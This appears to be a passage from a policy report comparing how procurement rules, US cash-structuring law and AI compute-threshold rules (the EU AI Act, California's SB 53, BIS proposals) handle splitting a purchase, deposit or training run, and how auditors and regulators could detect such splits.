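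Article 5 also deals with the trick in IACRC's example, buying labour and materials separately. The value of building works has to include any necessary supplies that the authority gives the contractor, so the authority can't make a project look smaller by buying the bricks itself.

US procurement rules add purchases together only if they belong to one "requirement", a term the FAR never defined precisely. Whether they do depends largely on what the office knew it needed when it placed the first order. The European test similarly looks at what the buyer planned, but the US test gives less guidance when different people in the same agency knew different things.

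None of these rules forbids a buyer to divide a contract. The EU even encourages it, because small companies can't bid for very large contracts. The new proposal would require buyers to actively consider dividing contracts for this reason, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Dividing a contract doesn't avoid competition as long as the buyer adds up the value of the lots, because the directive then applies to each one.

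Article 5 lets buyers award a few small lots without the full procedure. Each exempted lot of goods or services must be worth less than €80,000, and all the exempted lots together may make up at most 20 percent of the total value. With four furniture orders of €60,000, that limit is €48,000, so the council couldn't exempt even one of them. Without the 20 percent limit, a buyer could exempt every lot by making each one small enough.

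### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

Banks face the same problem in reporting cash, with far more transactions and much less information about each. Under the rules that implement the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a US bank must report to the Treasury when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and add up to more than $10,000 either paid in or taken out during one business day. All the bank's US branches count as a single bank.

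A bank can apply this rule almost mechanically, because any two sums of cash can be added together, whatever the money was for and whatever the customer intended. The phrase "on behalf of" also covers a person who sends four friends to make the deposits. But the rule only works if the bank knows about the connection, and it covers only one day at one bank. Four deposits of $6,000 require a report if they are all made on a Monday, but not if they are made on four different days.

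In the early 1980s, prosecutors tried to convict people who exploited this gap, with mixed success. One defendant, Anzalone, had bought a series of cashier's cheques from a Boston bank, each for less than $10,000. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 1985 because the duty to report was the bank's, and no law required Anzalone to tell the bank anything or to buy the cheques in one transaction. Since each purchase was lawful, the court could not treat the series as a crime.

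Congress responded in 1986 by making it a separate offence to structure a transaction, or help someone else do so, in order to evade the reporting requirement (now 31 U.S.C. 5324). Under the Treasury's regulations, structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days, and the total at any one bank on any one day need not exceed $10,000.

A prosecution for the new offence soon reached the Supreme Court. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost heavily at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada, and owed it $160,000. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino said it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to go round the local banks. The banks had to report large cash transactions too, so Ratzlaf bought a cheque for less than $10,000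 at each of several banks.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, because the penalty at the time applied only to someone who broke the law "willfully". There was little doubt that he knew about the reports and had divided the money to avoid them. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that structuring isn't always sinister. A small business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit. The dissenters thought it was enough that someone knew about the reporting rule and set out to defeat it.

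Congress agreed with the dissenters and changed the law within the year. It gave structuring its own penalty without the word "willfully". The government still has to prove that a defendant knew about the reporting requirement and divided the transaction to avoid it, but it no longer has to prove that the defendant knew doing so was a crime.

Any rule that adds up transactions needs a boundary, such as one day or one bank, and people who know the boundary can plan around it. If Congress had made banks add up a week's transactions, customers would have spread their deposits over a month, and banks would have had to report many more ordinary shopkeepers. The separate offence has no such boundary. It also applies to the customer, who plans the split, and not only to the bank, which may see just one piece.

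The offence also allows the government to punish people whose money and business are lawful. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 structuring investigations in which the Internal Revenue Service had seized money, and found that in 91 percent of them the money came from legal sources. Some of the owners were small businesses that regularly handled cash. A 2019 law limited such seizures to money that comes from an illegal source or that somebody structured to hide another crime. An offence based on purpose needs careful enforcement because a pattern of small deposits can look like evasion whatever the reason for it.

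### Four purchases of 60,000

The table applies the procurement rules to a buyer who needs furniture worth 240,000 and places four orders of 60,000 within a few months. The buyer is a city council with a threshold of €216,000 for the EU and WTO rules, and a federal agency for the US rule. The last two rows apply the cash-reporting rules to a customer who deposits $24,000 in cash in four deposits of $6,000. That total is 2.4 times the reporting threshold, the same ratio as 240,000 to 100,000.

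| Rule | Does it catch the split? | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive: lots and subdivision | Yes | The orders were for similar goods and belonged to one planned purchase. The buyer can answer with an objective reason |
| EU directive: 12-month rule | Yes, if the buyer uses the forward-looking method | The orders were regular, or the buyer intended to renew them |
| WTO agreement: ban on dividing | Yes | The buyer divided the purchase with the intention of escaping the agreement |
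| WTO agreement: recurring contracts | Yes, if all four fall within the period counted | The orders met one requirement and were for the same type of goods |
| US federal ban on dividing purchases | No | Nothing, because the total of $240,000 is below $350,000 |
| US cash reports: same-day rule | Only if the deposits are on one business day at one bank | The bank knew that the deposits were by or for the same person |
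| US structuring offence | Yes, on any days and at any banks | The customer knew about the reports and divided the cash to avoid them |

The American agency does not violate the ban on splitting because it could have placed a single $240,000 order under the same simplified procedures. Four orders of $100,000 would together exceed the threshold, so the ban would apply, but an auditor would still have to show that the agency split the purchase in order to use those procedures.

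The EU's rule on lots is the easiest to investigate, because the main facts are in the buyer's own plans and invoices. The structuring offence applies most broadly, but it requires proof of what a person knew and wanted. That was easy to show with Ratzlaf, who went from bank to bank in a casino's limousine. It is harder with an official who orders chairs in March and again in May, because the official can usually give a more plausible explanation.

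### How auditors find splits

Auditors generally begin with payment records. They group the payments by buyer and supplier, sort them by date, and look for payments close together that are each below the limit but together exceed it. The US Government Accountability Office recommends this kind of search in its 2003 guide to auditing purchase cards, the payment cards officials use for small orders. Amounts just below the limit make a group more suspicious, as does a contract that starts below the limit and later grows through amendments.

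An honest office can show these signs too, so auditors then read the files behind the payments. One request for 100 chairs followed by four orders for 25 is strong evidence of a split, and so is a single budget line or delivery that covers several orders.

If a contract in a project part-funded by the EU was artificially split, the Commission can take back up to the EU's whole contribution to that contract. Its 2019 guidelines on financial corrections treat artificial splitting much like failing to advertise a contract at all.

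Better data should make split purchases easier to find. The Commission's proposal would connect member states' purchasing systems and require proportionate measures against fraud, including tools such as Arachne+, which combines data from different sources and scores contracts for risk. Banks already watch for patterns in cash transactions that the same-day rule would miss, because they have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, including those that look like structuring.

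Buyers can still avoid the usual searches for split purchases. A search by supplier misses a buyer who gives each part to a different company, even though the EU rules count those parts together. A search within one office misses orders that four offices placed for the same project. If a group of schools claims to be separate operational units, an auditor has to look into who really made the decisions and controlled the money, which payment records rarely show.

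Aggregation rules also don't prevent contract shifting, the more common practice at Colombia's lower threshold, because the official underestimates the price of a single order and there are no parts to add together. Article 5 requires the estimate to be valid when the buyer invites bids, so a later price rise doesn't by itself put the buyer in breach. An auditor would have to show that the original estimate was unreasonable or dishonest.

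## Does dividing a training run across clusters or cloud providers avoid the count?

Dividing a training run does not avoid the count under the AI laws now in force. The thresholds in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to all the computation that goes into training a model, and neither definition includes any condition on where the computing happens or who owns the chips. If the developer in the earlier example trains its 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP model in four data centres, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, the total is still 2.4 times California's threshold, even if it rents the data centres from four different companies. New York and Illinois use California's counting rule, so the same will be true there from January 2027.

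Only concealment would help the developer, and how well that works depends on how easy a divided run is to detect.

A rule can also set its threshold on computing equipment instead of on models. Dividing a run can defeat such a rule even if nobody hides anything, and the first American rule of this kind had that gap.

### Thresholds for clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers had to report on large models, and anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The text in the Federal Register (2023) includes temporary definitions of both. The order covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. It covered a cluster that met three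 conditions:

- The machines were all in a single data centre.
- Network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second linked them.
- Together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real clusters take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose each of the developer's four data centres can perform 6 × 10^19 operations per second. Their combined capacity, 2.4 × 10^20, is well above the limit, but none reaches it alone. A reportable cluster had to be in a single data centre, so nobody had to add the four capacities together, however fast the connections between the sites, and the owner had no cluster to report. The developer still had to report the model, because the definition of a reportable model had no condition about location.

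The same condition left a larger gap elsewhere in the order. The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met all three conditions. If a foreign developer had divided the run among the four smaller data centres, the model would have failed the second test, and the cloud companies would have had nothing to report, however many operations it needed.

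In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to replace the temporary definitions for models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the single-data-centre condition, raised the network speed to more than 300 gigabits per second and kept the capacity limit at 10^20 operations per second. Four sites with fast enough links would have counted as one cluster. They wouldn't all have needed direct links to one another, because the machines only had to be "transitively" connected. If the first site was linked to the second and the second to the third, all three would have belonged to the same cluster.

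This was an improvement, but it replaced a condition about location with one about network speed, so four sites with slower links would still have been four clusters. BIS also did not say whether "data center networking" included a cable between two data centres, so an owner might have argued that even sites with fast links were separate clusters.

BIS also changed the test for models. The order counted operations per model, while the proposal counted them per training run, which it defined as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Four data centres working on one model at the same time are fairly clearly one process. But if they work on it one after another over several months, a developer could argue that each part is a separate run at 60 percent of the threshold. A developer could not have argued this under the order, because all the operations went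 into the same model.

The proposed timetable might have made the argument riskier. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS about any run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had to answer its questions within 30 days and, for seven more quarters, confirm if they had nothing new to report. A developer that had planned all four parts from the start would have had to decide early whether to report one large run or none. The EU's procurement rule on lots similarly depends on what the buyer planned at the outset. BIS expected the proposal to cover no more than 15 companies, so it could have asked each of them many questions.

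### Why the parts have to be joined

Unlike the orders in a split purchase, the parts of a training run have to transfer parameters if they run in sequence or exchange updates if they run at the same time, and both leave traces. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so training it in four successive parts would involve at least three transfers of that size. Training the parts at the same time normally involves far more traffic. Seferis and Fist point out that machines training the same model on different data usually exchange an amount of data similar to the model's size after every training step. Over 100,000 steps, that would be around 400,000 terabytes.

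An auditor of split purchases often has to guess from dates and descriptions whether several orders belonged together. An investigator of a split training run can look for more definite evidence, such as a very large file that left one data centre shortly before a new job started at another. This only helps if somebody kept the records and the investigator can get them from all the companies involved.

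Dividing a run also doesn't prove bad intentions. Developers have a good reason to spread their work out, because it's hard to get enough electricity in one place. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites predictions that the largest runs will need five gigawatts by 2030, roughly what New York City uses. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre. According to a chip analyst quoted in the article, Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. The article describes training across distant sites as feasible but somewhat less efficient.

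### How much this matters for policy

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in the autumn of 2024, argues that divided training could make compute thresholds useless. It is mainly about rules that would make data centres check the identity of large customers. If such a rule applies only above a certain amount of computing, anyone who wants to avoid the check knows exactly how much they can buy from each data centre without triggering it. The article describes this as unlikely for OpenAI and its main rivals, and as a greater worry with less well-known developers.

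It also acknowledged that the scenario might never become possible. Nobody knew then whether a developer could divide a large run among data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, or how many sites it could use. But the methods will probably improve, because big companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from better ones, mostly for reasons unrelated to reporting rules.

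Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both research the governance of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even counting all their sites together, so a government could keep track of those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already know which customers rent a lot of capacity, and could share that information to catch a customer who divides a run among several of them. A network of data centres would be hard to build in secret, because each would still be large and laying cables between them would require conspicuous construction work.

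However, according to Transformer, developers can spread out reinforcement learning more easily than pre-training because it needs fewer updates between chips, and it may make up a growing share of training. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI who talked to Transformer, called all this highly uncertain.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. Hyperdimensional's criticism is right about a threshold that each data centre applies to its own customers, but it doesn't apply to California's definition, under which the parts of a training run count together wherever they are. Heim and Pilz make a good case that a government could find out who has the chips. But no one can tell from a list of a dozen owners which of the thousands of jobs on those chips belong to the same model.

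Their argument is also strongest for the very largest models. A threshold of 10^26 is fixed, so as the largest runs grow and computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to reach it, and the list of companies to watch will get longer. Hyperdimensional argues against thresholds in general because a fixed number covers more and more of the industry.

### Adding up computing jobs

Seferis and Fist propose a way for cloud companies and a regulator to find the jobs that belong together. They make five assumptions:

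1. Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host the training of a frontier model.
2. These companies can record which hardware a job uses, how long it runs, how much data moves between machines and in and out of the data centre, and how much energy it takes, all without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can find out who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
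5. The developer is in a hurry.

Seferis and Fist think a developer will want to finish training within about 18 months, and a typical run takes about 100 days. They count it as a success if the fear of detection forces a developer to spread a run over three years or more, because other models will have overtaken the developer's model by then.

The cloud company first sorts jobs into "training", "potentially training" and "non-training". It compares three measurements with preset limits: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job is classed as training if it reaches all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, it is potentially training if it reaches one or two limits, and non-training if it reaches none.

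Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, so that the method detects small pieces of a large run. The developer in the example would have to split its run into at least 240 parts to bring each one down to this limit, and each part would still have to run slowly on a slow network. According to Seferis and Fist, disguising a job as something else doesn't help much either, because a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the operations that the training needs.

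The next step is to add up all of a customer's jobs that could be training. The total includes jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a certain amount of data. If it reaches the legal threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection. A second trigger is based on average speed. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that nobody who stayed below it could train a frontier model in less than three to four years. For a model of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, this is roughly 10^18 operations per second.

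Suppose the developer trains its model in four successive 30-day parts, each at a different data centre and each using 6 × 10^25 operations. The total passes 10^26 during the second part, so the developer goes on the list by then. The speed trigger could act sooner, because each part averages about 2.3 × 10^19 operations per second, more than 20 times the limit. If all four parts run at once and exchange updates, the method adds them up and gets 2.4 × 10^26. The method includes jobs that the customer has booked but not started, so an inspector could ask questions before any training takes place. Unlike the banks' same-day rule for cash, it adds up jobs over any period.

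### False alarms and missed runs

Seferis and Fist reason that their method would work, but they didn't test it on records of real or simulated jobs. They give no estimate of how often it would flag an innocent customer or miss a guilty one. Such a test would be difficult at the moment because the job data that some cloud companies have published doesn't represent the training of frontier models.

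The method could produce many false alarms because it adds successive jobs without checking whether the second continued the work of the first. A company that trained four unrelated models in a row, at 3 × 10^25 operations each, would look like a developer that had split one run of 1.2 × 10^26. The speed trigger is even more sensitive. A company that trained two small models one after the other, each with 10^24 operations over ten days, would average about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. That is enough to put it on the list, although its total is 2 percent of the legal threshold.

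Seferis and Fist are willing to accept some unnecessary inspections, partly because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That argument works for the trigger based on total operations but is weaker for the speed trigger, which would also catch much smaller companies. A regulator could raise the speed limit to spare them, but a developer willing to train slowly could then do more computation without exceeding it.

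Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method could miss a divided run if the parts hardly needed to communicate during training, because there would then be no reason to add together jobs that run at the same time. Experiments on small models had already reduced communication about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist reply that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be noticeable in a frontier run. In the example above, that would be around 400 terabytes, sent at regular intervals. They also doubted that the technique would work for much larger models, since the experiments they discuss used models with at most a billion parameters. Transformer mentions a later model with 10 billion, still far fewer than the 2 trillion in the example above. If the technique does improve, Seferis and Fist think regulators may need chips that can certify what they have computed.

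The method also depends on cloud companies to watch the developers, but some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. A developer that trains on its own chips would have to report itself. Enforcement would then depend on whether anybody checks its records, as it does for a government office that places its own orders.

The method's most important weakness against splitting is that it starts with one customer's identity and a list of that customer's jobs. If the developer has an account with each of four cloud companies, someone has to establish that all four accounts belong to it before adding up the jobs. Until then, each company sees one job of 6 × 10^25. The speed trigger might still lead to four separate inspections, but each inspector would find a model that seemed to be below the threshold. Linking the accounts is harder if the four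 customers are separate legal entities.

Seferis and Fist treat identification as mostly solved, because cloud companies already have to collect names, billing addresses and card details. But a company can collect these details without knowing who is behind the account. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

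### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government create that duty. A cloud company would have to identify any customer that was going to use more than a certain amount of computing, along with the customer's directors and the people who ultimately own or control it. The company would check this information against official registers and ask for a general description of the project. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one. It would have to tell the government about customers that matched a high-risk profile.

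The necessary data on computing is already in the bills. Cloud companies charge for each hour that a customer uses a chip, and they know how fast the chip is, so

maximum operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the example run would take about 67 million chip-hours at full speed, or nearly 17 million for each of the four parts. Buying that much computing would be a deliberate decision. Egan and Heim point out that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team.

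The formula gives the most operations the chips could have done, and real training is slower. If the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, each part takes two and a half times as many chip-hours as it would at full speed, and the formula applied to the billed hours gives 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A cloud company that relied on the formula would put each part over the 10^26 threshold without knowing about the other three. It would also put an honest customer's single run of 5 × 10^25 operations over the threshold. Customers also use computing for experiments and failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total could be two to four times the amount in the final training run.

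They also suggest warning levels, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Each of the four parts is at 60 percent, so each would set off the first warning even if the cloud company measured the operations exactly. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because the largest AI projects are so much bigger than the rest. If they are right, there should be few enough honest customers at 60 percent for a cloud company to look at each one.

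However, no warning level can reveal the total of the four parts unless the cloud companies share information. Egan and Heim recommend that they do so for customers who may be dividing their purchases. American competition law may restrict this because the companies are rivals. The government has said that companies may generally share information about cyberattacks, and Egan and Heim hoped for similar guidance on computing. Cryptography might also help, since one technique lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

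In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for cloud companies, which would keep records of computing, verify what customers tell regulators and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They criticise the existing plans for covering only foreign customers. Under Executive Order 14110, cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report the largest training runs among them, but an American developer with four American cloud accounts would not have appeared in these reports. They recommend including domestic customers above the threshold and applying the same rules to companies that train models in their own data centres, so that a company can't avoid the rules by saying it has no customer.

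According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the cash-reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks reported many more transactions, and customers tried harder to avoid the reports. If cloud companies started to report large customers reliably, attempts at compute structuring would probably increase too, at least among developers with something to hide.

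### The privacy objection

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and some sell services that make it technically impossible for the company to see a customer's data. AI developers need privacy more than most customers because their code, data and parameters are very valuable to competitors. Egan and Heim expected strong opposition from the industry to any scheme that threatened it. Strict American rules could also drive customers to cloud companies in other countries.

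They reply that the scheme doesn't need any of the secret material. Chip-hours, the type of cluster and the connections between the chips are enough to begin with, and the cloud company has all of these from the customer's order. Heim and colleagues likewise argue that cloud companies can tell roughly what kind of job a customer is running and how much computing it has used, mostly from information they already have. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers in reports to a central body.

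This is a good answer for the first stage, when a cloud company only has to notice that a customer is using a lot of computing, but it's less convincing after that. Egan and Heim admit that outsiders can't always tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Nor can anyone tell from a bill whether two training jobs worked on the same model. An inspector will need to see more to clear up each false alarm. Heim and colleagues say that nobody can currently verify details such as the training data without direct access to the customer's code and data. They hope that future hardware will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years.

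When identifiers replace names, the central body can add up the four parts only if all four cloud companies use the same identifier for the developer, so somebody has to match the real names first. Even without names, a list of all large training jobs would reveal a lot about who is about to release what. In its 2024 proposal, BIS called the information it planned to collect from companies "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

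### What became of these plans

The revocation of Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction behind both the cluster reports and the reports on foreign customers. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. Trump had ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021, before Biden's order, to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers as a defence against cyberattacks.

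California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check any customer who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. SB 53, which California passed a year later, places its main duties on developers, as do the laws in New York, Illinois and the EU. These laws rely mostly on the developer to report the total computing used.

A narrower American export control, in effect since November 19, 2026, deals with divided computing more directly than the earlier US definitions did, although it does not concern the reporting of AI models. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent company is. BIS (2026) said the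 rule was meant to prevent companies from getting round the limits on chip exports by using data centres in third countries. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet fell outside the export rules.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which measures the chips' computing capacity, not how much they have been used. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities whose networks let them share resources and work as one. A customer therefore can't avoid it by using a little capacity at each of several linked sites. This definition is closer to the court's test for building works, which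 is whether the parts serve one function, than to the single-data-centre condition of 2023.

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips, much as a bank's duty to add up cash deposits depends on what the bank knows. The exporter therefore has to learn something about the data centre's customers and their parent companies. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to find out whether the rule adds their sites together, and to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and the firm lists how the rule adds up linked sites among the main issues for companies to raise.

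## Does dividing the work among contractors, partners or subsidiaries avoid the count?

A developer that divides a training run among data centres must still count the compute used at all of them. When several organisations share the training, someone must first decide which of them is the developer, because the AI laws impose duties on a person or company. Hiring contractors doesn't avoid the thresholds, and a formal partnership probably doesn't either. But independent firms that train the same model one after another may avoid them in Europe and in some American states.

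Subsidiaries raise a different problem, which mostly concerns revenue. The three state laws combine the revenue of companies under common control, so a company that leaves the group can escape the heaviest duties without changing its training.

### Contractors

The EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that pays someone else to do the training is therefore still a provider. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a model that actor B develops on behalf of actor A. If A places the model on the market, A is the provider.

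Suppose the developer of the 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP model hires four contractors, and each does 6 × 10^25 FLOP of the training. The developer is still the provider of the finished model, which used 24 times the EU threshold. It can't restart the count by calling the last contractor's version a new model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, counts as part of the same model.

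The European Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), was less strict. Under that draft, a provider's own later work could create a "distinct model" if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the final text, such work never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

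The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and says it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission's page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), is dated July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) gives July 18, 2026, which is probably an error rather than the date of a revised version.

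The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of", a frontier model. The second phrase fits a company that orders the work from contractors. The person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. A developer could argue only weakly that its contractors, and not the developer itself, used the computing power, because a developer that rents chips from a cloud company also relies on machines that somebody else owns and runs. If renting didn't count as use, the law would miss many of the companies it was written for.

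If one contractor did the entire training run, California could treat both the contractor and its client as frontier developers, because the contractor would have trained the model and the client would have initiated the training. In Europe, only the client would be the provider.

Contracts also make this kind of split fairly easy to prove, because the invoices and emails they generate show whom the contractor was working for. Cases are harder when the second company is partly a customer. The Commission decides case by case whether the original provider or somebody else modified a model, and says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without handing over the parameters. The developer still controls the model, which suggests that the customer's fine-tuning should count toward the developer's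 total.

### Consortia

Several organisations can also build a model together, each contributing money, staff or computing. If a consortium has a model developed for it and places it on the market, the Commission says that the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Either way, the whole model has one provider, so four members with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would not be below the threshold.

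This works best when the consortium has an obvious coordinator. If four companies share the decisions equally and each releases the finished model under its own name, the Commission's example doesn't fit very well. The Commission could reasonably treat all four as providers, because each helped develop a model and put it on the market. The guidelines leave this to a case-by-case assessment.

The partners also can't leave the model without a provider by keeping its developer out of Europe. Normally, if a company outside the EU develops a model and another builds it into a product for the European market, the developer is the provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model from the EU market, the Commission treats the company that brings the product to Europe as the provider.

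The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly define "person" broadly, to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Four companies that agree to train a model together can therefore count as one person, with a total of 2.4 × 10^26 operations. California's definitions don't include "person". A joint venture set up as a company would presumably count as a person anyway, but a looser alliance could argue that no single person had used more than 10^26 operations. The best reply to that argument would be that the company leading the project initiated the training and intended to use the combined computing power.

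### Independent firms in a chain

Companies often take a model that someone else has released and train it further. The Commission calls such a company a downstream modifier, as long as it is distinct from the original provider and isn't acting on its behalf. Most modifications are small, and the Commission didn't want every modifier to take on a provider's duties. It says that a modifier becomes a provider only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its guidelines offer a numerical test for this, which they call an "indicative criterion":

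compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The Commission made the test relative because the same amount of extra data takes more computing on a larger model. Under the formula C = 6ND, computing (C) is proportional to the amount of data (D) if the number of parameters (N) stays the same. A modifier therefore exceeds the threshold when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

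This is a sensible way to measure how much a company has changed a model. But the 10^25 threshold applies to the total computation used to train the model, so a modification can take the model over the threshold and still be too small to make the modifier a provider.

Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The firm doesn't have to notify the Commission, because the model is below the notification threshold of 10^25. An independent firm then trains the model further with 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and puts the result on the market. A third of the original compute is 3 × 10^24, so the second firm is just below the one-third threshold. Together, the two firms used 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19 percent above the notification threshold. The table shows who would have to notify the Commission about this model and some close variations on it, if everyone applied the one-third test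 literally.

| Who does the further training | Compute added | Total | Who must notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | The original developer |
| A contractor working for it | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | The original developer |
| An independent firm | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.19 × 10^25 | Nobody |
| An independent firm | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.21 × 10^25 | The independent firm |

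The first three models could be identical. In the third row, the original developer isn't responsible for work that someone else did on their own account. The duty to notify falls on providers, and the second firm isn't a provider.

The guidelines' annex on counting compute seems to support the opposite conclusion. It requires a developer who builds on existing parameters to include the computation that produced them. The modified model's total is therefore 1.19 × 10^25, enough for the law to presume under Article 51 that it has high-impact capabilities. But the annex explains how a provider should count compute and doesn't determine who is a provider.

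The second firm might still have to report the model. The one-third test is only indicative, and the Commission could decide that taking a model past the legal threshold is a significant change in systemic risk. It could also cite the Act's definition of a provider, which contains no one-third test. The firm would reply that it relied on the Commission's published number. The guidelines' section on modifiers who become providers of models with systemic risk also covers only models that were already in that class before the modification. The guidelines as written probably require no one to report this model, and the annex doesn't settle the matter.

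With one modifier, the gap is narrow. The original model must have used more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since adding a third to anything smaller doesn't take it past 10^25. More modifiers widen the gap. The guidelines don't specify whether a third firm should compare its compute with that of the first model or of the version it received. If it's the version received, each firm can add almost a third to the total, and 12 further firms could take a model from 9 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider. If it's always the first model, reaching that total would take more than 75 further firms. A developer would struggle to arrange either chain while keeping the firms independent of it.

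The test also has an odd result for firms that know little about the model they are modifying. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. For a model without systemic risk, that number is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 FLOP is the threshold above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. The second firm's 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP is 87 times the substitute number. The firm would therefore become a provider, with at least the ordinary duties to document its modification, because it did not know how much compute was used to train the original model.

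Providers may also choose how to estimate compute, provided that in their best judgement the figure is accurate to within 30 percent. A modification honestly reported at 2.9 × 10^24 might really have used 3.7 × 10^24, well over a third of the original. So the difference between the last two rows of the table is smaller than the error the Commission allows.

### Wording that would close the chain

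The April draft would have covered the chain. It treated a modifier as the provider of a model with systemic risk in two situations. In the first, the original model already had systemic risk and the modifier used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the second, the original model was below the threshold, but the original compute and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and the modifier knew the original compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. This second rule would have required the second firm in the example to notify the Commission and assess the whole model's systemic risks.

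The Commission reasoned in the draft that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because it was below the threshold, so somebody should assess the larger model built from it. This is a good argument, and the Commission didn't answer it in the July guidelines. It dropped the second rule and replaced the fixed number in the first with a third of the original model's compute.

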